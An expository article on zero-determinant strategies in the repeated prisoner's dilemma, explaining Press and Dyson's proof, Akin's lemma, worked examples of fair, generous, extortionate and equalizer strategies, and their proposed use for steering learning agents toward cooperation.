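# Zero-determinant strategies as a way to steer multi-agent systems

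## Repeated games and the claim about steering

A zero-determinant strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that lets one player fix a linear relation between its own average payoff and the other player's, whatever the other player does. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson introduced these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Evolutionary game theorists first used them to study how cooperation arises and survives. Researchers who train several artificial agents in a shared environment have since become interested in using them to steer those agents. If the relation slopes upward, the two payoffs rise and fall together, so an opponent that pursues only its own payoff also raises the other player's. A group of self-interested agents might then come to cooperate with nobody in charge.

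### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the work on these strategies concerns one game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Without the story, the prisoner's dilemma has two players who each choose, in ignorance of the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's first:

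| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Both prefer a swap to no swap, but each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does.

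A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, game theorists say it *dominates* cooperating. A player can see this from its own payoffs alone, so better information about the other player would not help. If both players follow this reasoning, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

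A *best response* to the other player's strategy is a strategy that earns as much as possible against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, defection is the best response to every strategy, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

If two players took turns exploiting each other in the repeated game, they would average 2.5 apiece, less than the 3 they would each get from steady mutual cooperation. Cooperating every round is therefore the best the pair can do together.

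### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's last move, so a player who defects now may be worse off later. This no longer deters defection if the number of rounds is fixed and both players know it. In the last of a hundred rounds, no later move can punish defection, so both players defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

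Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming a fixed probability that another round follows each one, called the *discount factor* and written δ. δ can also represent patience, as the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's, and the mathematics is the same either way. With δ = 0.9 a game lasts ten rounds on average, and with δ = 0.99 it lasts a hundred.

A player's *long-run payoff* is its average payoff per round over the whole game, with later rounds weighted less if there is discounting:

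long-run payoff = (1 − δ) × (payoff in round 0 + δ × payoff in round 1 + δ² × payoff in round 2 + …)

The factor (1 − δ) puts the result on the same scale as the table, so a player that earns 3 in every round has a long-run payoff of 3. Without discounting (δ = 1), the long-run payoff is the limit of the average payoff per round as the number of rounds grows, provided that this limit exists. Press and Dyson studied the undiscounted case.

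A strategy for the repeated game gives a probability of cooperating after every possible history of play. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so most theory concentrates on *memory-one strategies*, in which the probability depends only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0). A player using (1, ¼, 1, ¼) always cooperates after the other cooperates, and cooperates with probability ¼ after the other defects.

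Two memory-one strategies will come up repeatedly. A player using *tit-for-tat*, (1, 0, 1, 0), cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift*, (1, 0, 0, 1), also begins by cooperating, then repeats its own last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1.

Researchers restrict strategies to one round of memory mainly for convenience. There are 16 strategies that never randomise if the player remembers one round, and 65,536 if the player remembers two. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) cites this growth as one obstacle to studying longer memories. It also notes that people in experiments often consider more than the last round, particularly when players sometimes defect by mistake.

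In the repeated game, the best response depends on the opponent. Against a player that always cooperates, the best response is still to defect in every round and collect 5 each time. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a long-run payoff of 5 − 4δ. This is worse than the 3 from steady cooperation when δ exceeds ½. A player could instead alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The long-run payoff is then 5/(1 + δ), which falls below 3 only when δ exceeds ⅔. According to *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015), these are the only two alternatives to steady cooperation that need checking. With the payoffs used here, a player facing tit-for-tat therefore does best by always cooperating if δ is above ⅔, which corresponds to an average game of more than three rounds.

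Some rules punish defection without deterring it. A player using win-stay, lose-shift goes back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection, so a permanent defector collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. Without discounting, this averages 3, the same as cooperating, and with any discounting it is worth more. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore narrowly fails to deter defection with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though it succeeds in games where the temptation is smaller.

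Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Two players who always defect are still in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Results called *folk theorems* show that, if future payoffs matter enough, a very wide range of other outcomes are also equilibria, including cooperation in any chosen fraction of the rounds. These theorems do not single out the good equilibria, and learning agents do not reliably find them. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) cites evidence that agents which adjust their behaviour step by step to raise their own payoffs end up in inefficient equilibria, and gives this as a reason to ask how one might shape their incentives.

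### The claim

The proposal to use zero-determinant strategies for steering relies on the fact that one player's choice of strategy changes what is best for the other. In its strongest form, the claim is that one player, here called the *enforcer*, can unilaterally adopt and keep to a strategy under which the opponent's best course is also the best course for both players. The enforcer would rely only on the opponent's self-interest, without messages, payments or a central authority to supervise them.

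In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) make the claim for multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents with partly conflicting interests learn at once. They describe an agent that can "single-handedly align incentives with an opponent", with fair and efficient results when the opponent optimises its own payoff. They argue that this makes a game of mixed motives cooperative from the opponent's perspective.

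Tit-for-tat already makes cooperation the best response of a patient opponent, and Glynatsi and colleagues use the name *partner strategies* for all rules that never defect first and leave the other player unable to do better than by cooperating fully. An upward-sloping relation between the two payoffs adds a guarantee about what happens while the opponent is still learning. McAvoy and colleagues distinguish two aims. The first is that the opponent's best response should lead both players to a chosen outcome, and the second is that every change that improves the opponent's own payoff should bring both players closer to that outcome. A partner strategy may achieve only the first, and the enforcer's payoff may then fall for a while as the opponent learns. If both payoffs must lie on one rising line, any change that raises the opponent's payoff also raises the enforcer's, as *Performance of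 Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) also points out. This matters most when the opponent learns slowly or might stop halfway.

To steer, the enforcer must stick to its rule even when another would give it a higher payoff. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player gets 3 per round when it could get 5 by defecting. McAvoy and colleagues openly accept that the enforcer in effect stops acting as a player and relies on the opponent to raise both payoffs.

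### Three questions inside the claim

Early reactions to Press and Dyson's paper tended to conflate several issues. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the writer William Poundstone concluded that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". The mathematician Mike Shulman objected to such readings in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent in a match, because it scored highly through mutual cooperation with many partners. A strategy that controls one opponent's payoff does not necessarily succeed against many opponents, and neither result guarantees a good outcome for the players. When assessing the steering claim, it helps to consider separately what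 a strategy can enforce, how other players respond, and whether the players benefit.

Whether a player can enforce the relation depends on the payoffs, the discount factor, the number of players and how accurately they act and observe, but not on what the opponent wants. Hilbe and colleagues cite this independence in reply to economists who saw little new in the strategies, since the folk theorems had already shown that a player can hold a rational opponent to almost any reasonable division of payoffs by threatening to defect for ever. That threat works only on an opponent that cares about its payoff, whereas an enforced relation also holds against one that plays at random or out of spite.

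Whether the opponent responds depends heavily on its motives and abilities. If it always defects against tit-for-tat, both players get about 1 a round, even though the relation between their payoffs still holds. For anything to improve, the opponent has to want a higher payoff, find the behaviour that brings it, and accept the terms. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (2026) states that a controller can direct the course of the game as long as the opponent is rational and optimises for itself. Press and Dyson expected trouble from an opponent that understands what the enforcer is doing. Such an opponent may refuse to cooperate, lowering its own payoff, in the hope of forcing better terms. The game then resembles an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both worse off.

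Even a willing opponent can fail to find the response that the incentives favor. McAvoy and colleagues regard that as the opponent's problem, since the enforcer only has to align the incentives. That is a sensible limit for a theorem, but somebody who wants a working group of cooperative agents also needs the agents to respond to those incentives. One learner's response also doesn't determine what happens in a population. The evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the same online discussion that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponents adapt as individuals rather than evolve. In an evolving population, a successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself.

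*Is the result good for everyone?* A rising line means that the players gain together, but it doesn't determine how much each gains. Press and Dyson focused mostly on relations that give the enforcer the larger share. Both players can then do better than under mutual defection, even though the opponent gets a poor deal and their total falls short of the 6 that mutual cooperation yields. The payoffs also cover only the players. Press and Dyson mention cartel pricing among the behaviours that researchers have modelled with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that keep their prices high are cooperating in the sense of the game, but the payoff table leaves out the customers who pay those prices.

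## How one player's strategy fixes a relation between payoffs

An enforcer with a zero-determinant strategy holds the two long-run payoffs to a relation of the form

opponent's payoff = s × enforcer's payoff + (1 − s) × l

The *slope* s is the change in the opponent's payoff for each extra point the enforcer gets. The *baseline* l is the payoff at which the two are equal. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) that this is also what the strategy earns against a copy of itself. With s = ½ and l = 3, for example, the opponent always gets 1.5 plus half the enforcer's payoff. The opponent's behaviour determines where on this line the two payoffs fall, but cannot move them off it.

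There are two proofs of this. Press and Dyson's proof gave the strategies their name. The other is shorter, covers more opponents and makes it much easier to see why the result is true.

### The determinant

Press found the strategies by accident. In the online discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, he recalled writing a program to search for memory-one strategies from which neither player could deviate without loss. The program kept crashing, and the points where it crashed all lay on one plane. He had assumed that a player's strategy always affects its own score, but at those points it doesn't. He showed the problem to Dyson, who emailed him the general result a day later.

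The derivation starts with two memory-one players, an enforcer and an opponent. The enforcer cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after CC, CD, DC and DD. The opponent's probabilities, q₁ to q₄, follow the same order but from its own point of view. When the enforcer cooperates and the opponent defects, the enforcer sees CD and the opponent sees DC, so the opponent next cooperates with probability q₃. The players move independently, so the chance of going from CD to CC is p₂q₃. Sixteen such products describe a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

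Over a long game, the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD usually settle to fixed values v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. The enforcer's long-run average payoff per round is then 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄, and the opponent's is 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄.

Press and Dyson solve for these shares with Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations using determinants. If each outcome is assigned a number, f₁ to f₄, the long-run average of these numbers is D(f) divided by D(1), where D(f) is the determinant of the following matrix and D(1) is the same determinant with ones in the last column.

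| Both players | Enforcer alone | Opponent alone | Numbers to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The second column contains nothing that the opponent controls. Press and Dyson get it by adding two columns of the original matrix, which leaves the determinant unchanged. In the second row, the sum is p₂q₃ + p₂(1 − q₃) − 1. The opponent's probability q₃ cancels, leaving p₂ − 1, because the enforcer cooperates after CD with probability p₂ whatever the opponent does in that round.

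Now let the numbers in the last column be a combination of the two players' payoffs, α × (enforcer's payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ, worked out separately for each outcome. If the enforcer chooses p₁ to p₄ so that the second column equals this last column, the matrix has two identical columns and its determinant is zero. The long-run average of the combination must then be zero as well:

α × (enforcer's payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ = 0

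This holds for every choice of q₁ to q₄. Rearranging it gives the relation with slope s and baseline l.

The proof so far covers only opponents with a fixed memory-one strategy, but Press and Dyson extend it in two appendices. An opponent with a longer memory can react to events that the enforcer has forgotten, but to the enforcer this older history works like "a peculiar kind of random number generator". Averaging over it gives a memory-one strategy that would have produced the same payoffs. A similar averaging argument covers an opponent that changes its strategy between rounds, however quickly.

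The formula also fails when the shares depend on how the game began. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, depending on their opening moves. D(1) is then zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The players still get equal payoffs in all three cases, but we can no longer use the determinant to prove it.

### The average change in cooperation

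Fifteen years earlier, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) had described a simpler method in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. It uses memory-one strategies that give every opponent the same long-run payoff, which the player can set in advance. They called these strategies *equalizers*; in the notation used here, they are the strategies with s = 0. Sigmund and Nowak later conceded that they had missed the much larger family that includes equalizers.

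After Press and Dyson's paper appeared, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) adapted the 1997 proof to the whole family. Ethan Akin then turned it into a statement about every memory-one strategy. His paper *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) credits the proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, but other researchers now call the result Akin's lemma.

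The argument tracks a single quantity, the probability c(t) that the enforcer cooperates in round t. Let v₁(t) to v₄(t) be the probabilities that round t ends in CC, CD, DC or DD. The enforcer cooperates in the first two of these outcomes, so

c(t) = v₁(t) + v₂(t)

Its strategy then determines how likely it is to cooperate in the next round:

c(t + 1) = p₁v₁(t) + p₂v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change from one round to the next:

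c(t + 1) − c(t) = (p₁ − 1)v₁(t) + (p₂ − 1)v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t)

Now add up these changes over N rounds. On the left, everything cancels except the last term and the first, c(N + 1) − c(1). Both are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. Dividing by N gives the average change per round, which must shrink towards zero as N grows. The long-run shares therefore satisfy

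(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

The four coefficients are the entries of the "enforcer alone" column in Press and Dyson's matrix, but this derivation doesn't use the opponent's strategy. The opponent affects how often each outcome occurs, but not how the enforcer reacts to it. The derivation therefore holds even if the opponent remembers the whole game, changes its rule every round or knows the enforcer's strategy in full. The enforcer needs to know only the payoffs and the last round's moves.

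Every memory-one strategy imposes a constraint of this kind, but the constraint usually does not translate into a relation between payoffs. For win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), it reduces to v₂ = v₄, which means the player is exploited exactly as often as both players defect. Since the four shares must also add up to 1, two of them remain free, and the pair of payoffs can range over an area. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen plotted the payoffs that win-stay, lose-shift allows and got a polygon. Zero-determinant strategies are the special case in which the constraint depends on the outcomes only through the payoffs, so the possible payoff pairs lie on a line.

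Even a simple strategy can confine the payoffs to a line. A player that always defects leaves only two possible outcomes, with payoffs of (5, 0) and (1, 1), so the long-run payoffs must lie on the line between those points. That line slopes downwards, so the defector's payoff falls as the opponent's rises. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen show that every strategy that ignores the opponent's moves produces a downward slope. Steering needs an upward slope, so the enforcer has to react to what the opponent does.

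### Correcting the last round

The equations have a fairly intuitive reading. Call the *imbalance* of a round the gap between what the relation prescribes for the opponent and what the opponent actually got:

imbalance = s × (enforcer's payoff this round) + (1 − s) × l − (opponent's payoff this round)

A positive imbalance means that the opponent got too little, and a negative one that it got too much. After each round, an enforcer with a zero-determinant strategy starts from the move it has just made, counting 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and shifts its probability of cooperating in proportion to the imbalance:

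probability of cooperating next = (1 or 0) + φ × imbalance

The number φ (phi) sets the strength of the correction. Compared with repeating its last move, the enforcer is less likely to cooperate if the opponent got too much and more likely to cooperate if the opponent got too little.

A single correction may well fail to undo the imbalance that prompted it, since the opponent can do anything in the next round. It works over the whole game because of the sum in the previous proof. With this rule, each change in c(t) is φ times the expected imbalance, so

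c(N + 1) = c(1) + φ × (total expected imbalance over N rounds)

The enforcer's probability of cooperating therefore also tracks how far the cumulative payoffs have departed from the relation it enforces. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, this total departure can never exceed 1/φ in either direction, so the average departure per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

An enforcer using a memory-one equalizer needs to remember only the previous round to hold an opponent's long-run average payoff to a target. Boerlijst and colleagues mention a more obvious method, in which the player cooperates until the opponent's average exceeds the target, defects until it falls below, and repeats. This also works, but the player has to keep track of all the opponent's past payoffs.

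### The recipe and a worked case

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the correction rule gives these four probabilities of cooperating:

- after CC: 1 − φ(1 − s)(3 − l)
- after CD: 1 − φ[5 − (1 − s)l]
- after DC: φ[5s + (1 − s)l]
- after DD: φ(1 − s)(l − 1)

*Partners or rivals?* by Hilbe and colleagues gives the general version, which holds for any payoffs and adjusts for discounting. Without discounting, the opening move doesn't affect the relation.

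Setting s = ½, l = 3 and φ = 1/5 gives a *generous* strategy, meaning that its line passes through mutual cooperation and the enforcer bears more of any shortfall than the other player does.

| Last round | Enforcer got | Opponent got | Relation prescribes for opponent | Imbalance | Enforcer cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
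| DC | 5 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The strategy is therefore (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2). Suppose the opponent always defects, so only CD and DD can occur. Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which the enforcer cooperates. This share stays the same from one round to the next, so x = 0.3x + 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 2/9. The enforcer gets 0 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, for a long-run payoff of 7/9. The opponent gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, for 17/9, which is 1.5 plus half the enforcer's payoff, as the relation requires. Relative to that relation, the opponent gets 3.5 too much in two of every nine rounds on average and 1 too little in the other seven, so the deviations cancel.

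If the opponent always cooperates, the enforcer cooperates with probability 0.8 after a round in which it defected. Once it cooperates, it never defects again, so both players get 3 per round in the long run.

The next table adds two more opponents. One chooses its move by tossing a fair coin each round. The other cooperates every third round and defects in the rest, regardless of what the enforcer does. No memory-one strategy could reliably produce this pattern, because the player has to distinguish its first defection after cooperating from its second.

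| Opponent | Enforcer cooperates | Enforcer's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 22% of rounds | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Cooperates every third round | 45% | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Tosses a coin | 59% | 2.12 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In each row the opponent's payoff is half of the enforcer's plus 1.5, apart from rounding.

### Tit-for-tat as a special case

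If s = 1, the baseline drops out of the recipe and the opponent's payoff must equal the enforcer's. The enforcer's probabilities of cooperating are 1 after CC, 1 − 5φ after CD, 5φ after DC and 0 after DD. Setting φ = 1/5, the largest value that keeps these between 0 and 1, gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Smaller values give strategies that react less strongly to the opponent's last move, such as (1, ½, ½, 0), and these also equalise the payoffs.

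When the opponent defects while a tit-for-tat player cooperates, the tit-for-tat player then defects until the opponent cooperates. In that round, the tit-for-tat player gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. Only after that can the opponent exploit the tit-for-tat player again. The two kinds of lopsided round alternate, so the players' total scores never differ by more than 5 points.

Press called tit-for-tat "mathemagical", because it was by no means obvious to him that copying the opponent's last move should guarantee an equal score. Anyone who knew only this example, Press and Dyson add, might have supposed that a player could tie the two payoffs together only on equal terms. (They describe unequal terms by the extortion factor χ, which is 1/s.)

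### Which relations a player can enforce

The determinant argument works for any α, β and γ, but the recipe must also produce four probabilities of cooperating that lie between 0 and 1. It starts from 1 if the enforcer has just cooperated, which it can only lower, and from 0 if the enforcer has just defected, which it can only raise. The imbalance must therefore be zero or negative after CC and CD, and zero or positive after DC and DD.

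For slopes below 1, the condition after CC requires l to be at most 3, and the condition after DD requires it to be at least 1, so the baseline must lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For slopes above 1, the same conditions would require l to be at least 3 and at most 1, which is impossible. The enforcer can therefore make the opponent's payoff rise as fast as its own, but no faster. The conditions after CD and DC together rule out slopes below −1. They also narrow the choice of baseline for some negative slopes. With s = −½, for example, l must be at least 5/3. For any slope from 0 up to 1, every baseline from 1 to 3 is available if φ is small enough.

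An enforcer cannot fix its own payoff either. Press and Dyson found only one candidate strategy, (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats the player's opening move forever. It satisfies the equations only because the player's probability of cooperating never changes, and it does not fix the player's payoff.

The correction strength φ also has an upper limit, because the largest imbalance must not push a probability below 0 or above 1. In the worked case the largest imbalance is 4, so φ can be at most ¼. Within that limit, φ affects how fast the payoffs approach the line but not the line itself, which is why *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls it the convergence factor. Halving φ to 1/10 turns the worked strategy into (1, 0.65, 0.4, 0.1). Against a permanent defector, this player still ends up cooperating two times in nine, but the gap between its current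 probability of cooperating and 2/9 shrinks by only 45% each round, compared with 90% for the original.

The four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy must satisfy an exact equation, so Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund describe the family as a three-dimensional set inside the four-dimensional cube of memory-one strategies. With the usual payoffs, the equation is 2p₂ + 2p₃ = 3p₁ + p₄ − 1. The worked strategy satisfies it, with 2.2 on both sides, but win-stay, lose-shift does not, with 0 on the left and 3 on the right. A memory-one strategy picked at random has no chance of satisfying the equation, so an enforcer has to choose its probabilities deliberately.

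### When the averages never settle

Without discounting, the limit that defines a long-run payoff need not exist. For example, an opponent facing tit-for-tat could cooperate in rounds 2 and 3, defect in rounds 4 to 9, cooperate in rounds 10 to 27, defect in rounds 28 to 81, and continue with blocks that triple in length. Both players get about 3 per round in the cooperative blocks and about 1 in the others. Each block is twice as long as all the earlier rounds combined, so both players' overall averages keep swinging between roughly 2.5 and 1.5. Neither player then has a long-run payoff, and a theorem about long-run payoffs doesn't apply.

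In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (October 2026), the physicist Masahiko Ueda uses this example to argue for stating the result as a bound on the total expected imbalance after any number of rounds, rather than as a limit. For a strategy built with the recipe above, the bound is 1/φ, which is 5 points for both tit-for-tat and the worked strategy. The two averages in the example may never settle, but after N rounds they are within 5/N of each other.

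Ueda also simulated an equalizer with l = 2 and φ = 1/3, which is the strategy (⅔, 0, ⅔, ⅓), against an opponent that moves at random. Averaged over a million runs, the opponent's total stayed within the predicted 3 points of the target total, which is 2 points per round.

Earlier work had largely removed the convergence assumption, though Ueda presents its removal as new. Akin showed that the relation holds for every value to which the averages keep returning, even if they never settle. Hilbe and colleagues noted in a footnote that the average imbalance tends to zero even when the separate payoffs have no limit. The bound is implicit in the step of Akin's proof where the sum of the changes cannot exceed 1. Ueda's contribution is to state the bound explicitly and prove it for games with any finite number of actions and any number of players.

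For steering, the bound is more useful than the limit because it applies to games of finite length. With the worked strategy, the expected average payoffs are within 0.05 points of the line after 100 rounds and within 0.005 after 1,000, whatever the opponent does. In any single game, the enforcer's randomised moves add noise. For φ = 1/5, the noise in the total imbalance has a standard deviation of at most 2.5 times the square root of the number of rounds, so at most 250 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.025 per round.

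## What each kind of relation does to the opponent's incentives

With the usual payoffs and a slope from 0 to 1, the payoffs fall at one end of the enforced line if the opponent always defects and at the other if it always cooperates. Any other strategy gives payoffs between the two. The difference between the opponent's payoffs at the two ends is therefore how much it can gain by cooperating.

The table compares one strategy of each main kind. Tit-for-tat represents the *fair* strategies, those with s = 1. The generous strategy is the one worked out above, and the equalizer is the one Ueda simulated in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. The *extortionate* strategy, from Press and Dyson, makes the enforcer's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times the opponent's. Each payoff pair lists the enforcer first.

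| Enforcer's strategy | Slope and baseline | Opponent always defects | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: (1, 0, 1, 0) | s = 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Generous: (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | s = ½, l = 3 | 0.78, 1.89 | 3, 3 |
| Extortionate: (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | s = ⅓, l = 1 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Equalizer: (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | s = 0, l = 2 | 0.75, 2 | 3.67, 2 |

An opponent that switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 2 points per round against tit-for-tat, 1.11 against the generous strategy, 0.91 against the extortionate one and nothing against the equalizer. The enforcer gains 2, 2.22, 2.73 and 2.92 points, respectively. In each case the opponent's gain is s times the enforcer's.

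Any positive slope therefore gives the opponent an incentive to cooperate. Press and Dyson call the game "dilemma-free" for an opponent facing a fixed extortionate strategy, because the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's even more. Generosity weakens this incentive, however. A permanent defector gets 1.89 against the generous enforcer, almost double what it gets against tit-for-tat, so it has less to gain by changing. Against a generous strategy with a slope of 0.9, it would get only 1.16.

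Extortion weakens the opponent's incentive to cooperate by offering less for cooperation. As the slope approaches zero, a fully cooperative opponent's payoff falls towards 1, which it could get by defecting, while the enforcer's rises towards 4.33. Press and Dyson conclude that there is a limit to how much the enforcer can extort, because the opponent must still have some reason to cooperate.

An equalizer gives the opponent no incentive to choose one strategy over another. The opponent gets 2 whatever it does, while the enforcer gets anything from 0.75 to 3.67 depending on what the opponent does. Press and Dyson suggest that an enforcer could still steer the opponent by changing the target payoff over time, raising it when the opponent's recent moves have some property the enforcer likes and lowering it when they don't. It could reward almost any pattern of behaviour this way, including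 patterns unrelated to cooperation. It would have to change the target slowly, because the opponent's behaviour only becomes clear after many rounds.

### Better off than what?

Suppose the opponent has learned to cooperate fully with the extortionate enforcer. Compared with mutual defection, the enforcer gains 2.73 and the opponent gains 0.91. Compared with mutual cooperation, the enforcer gains 0.73 but the opponent loses 1.09, so their total falls from 6 to 5.64. Steering by extortion therefore makes both players better off if they would otherwise have been stuck in mutual defection, but if they would otherwise have kept cooperating, the enforcer gains and the opponent loses.

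The total falls because, when the opponent always cooperates, the enforcer can average more than 3 only by sometimes defecting. Each time it defects, it gets 2 points more than from mutual cooperation and the opponent gets 3 less, so the opponent loses 1.5 points for every extra point the enforcer gains.

The enforcer can also do worse than it would by defecting. Against a permanent defector, it gets 0.78 with the generous strategy and 0.75 with the equalizer, but would get 1 if it defected as well.

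### When the top of the line is the best joint outcome

The opponent's best response maximises the players' total only if the line passes through mutual cooperation, as it does for fair and generous strategies. Mutual cooperation must also be the best joint outcome, which it is when twice the mutual-cooperation payoff exceeds the sum of the two unequal payoffs (5 and 0 in the usual game).

Akin proves this by adding up the players' payoffs in each outcome. With the usual payoffs, the totals are 6 after CC, 5 after CD or DC, and 2 after DD. The average total can reach 6 only if practically every round is CC.

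If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, players who take turns exploiting each other average 4 each, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat still equalises the two players' payoffs, so the opponent still raises both by raising its own. But its best response is now to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which gives each player 4. The steering therefore works if the aim is a high total payoff, but not if the aim is cooperation in every round.

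Hilbe and colleagues exclude such games when they analyse efficient cooperation, because taking turns is hard to coordinate when players remember only one round. After mutual defection, they can't tell which of them broke the sequence. A player with a longer memory can avoid this problem.

A similar condition applies at the bottom of the line. Suppose mutual defection paid 2.8 instead of 1, with the other usual payoffs unchanged. An opponent of tit-for-tat would still get 3 by always cooperating, but only 2.5 by alternating, less than the 2.8 it gets by always defecting. The players' payoffs remain aligned, but both fall at first as the opponent moves from defection towards cooperation. Press and Dyson found the same problem with extortionate strategies. An opponent that always defects gains from a first small step towards cooperation only if the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator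 and cooperating against a defector add up to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 2 × 1.

Equal payoffs also depend on the game staying the same from round to round. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma game* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) shows that when two different payoff tables alternate, a fair strategy may not exist, even if the tables average out to a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat can then fail to equalise the payoffs.

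### Partners and rivals

Partner strategies, which never defect first, also make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent, even when they don't enforce a linear relation between the payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues define them more strictly than Glynatsi and colleagues do, requiring that the opponent's long-run payoff fall below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 whenever the player's does. The opponent can therefore get 3 only if the player does too. Two players who both use partner strategies cooperate in every round and are in a Nash equilibrium.

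Akin worked out exactly which memory-one strategies qualify when there is no discounting. With the usual payoffs, a player that opens with cooperation and always cooperates after CC is a partner if its other three probabilities satisfy

p₄ < 1 − p₂  and  p₃ < 1.5 × (1 − p₂)

Here 1 − p₂ is the probability that the player retaliates after the opponent has exploited it. On the left-hand sides, p₄ and p₃ are the probabilities that the player returns to cooperation after mutual defection and after exploiting the opponent, respectively. A partner can return to cooperation, but not so readily that the opponent gains by exploiting it. Tit-for-tat satisfies both conditions, with 0 < 1 and 1 < 1.5. Win-stay, lose-shift fails the first, which would require 1 < 1.

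For a zero-determinant strategy with a baseline of 3, the recipe in the last section gives p₄ = 2φ(1 − s), p₃ = φ(3 + 2s) and 1 − p₂ = φ(2 + 3s). Both inequalities then reduce to s > 0. Generous strategies have a positive slope s, so they are all partner strategies.

The borderline case is the equalizer with s = 0 and l = 3, for example (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). If both players use it, both get 3 and neither can gain by changing strategy. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who know about zero-determinant strategies might agree to do this. But an opponent that always defects also gets 3, and leaves the enforcer with 0.5. In Akin's classification, the equalizer is of "Nash type", meaning that it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but it is not "good", which would also require every best response to give both players the full cooperative payoff.

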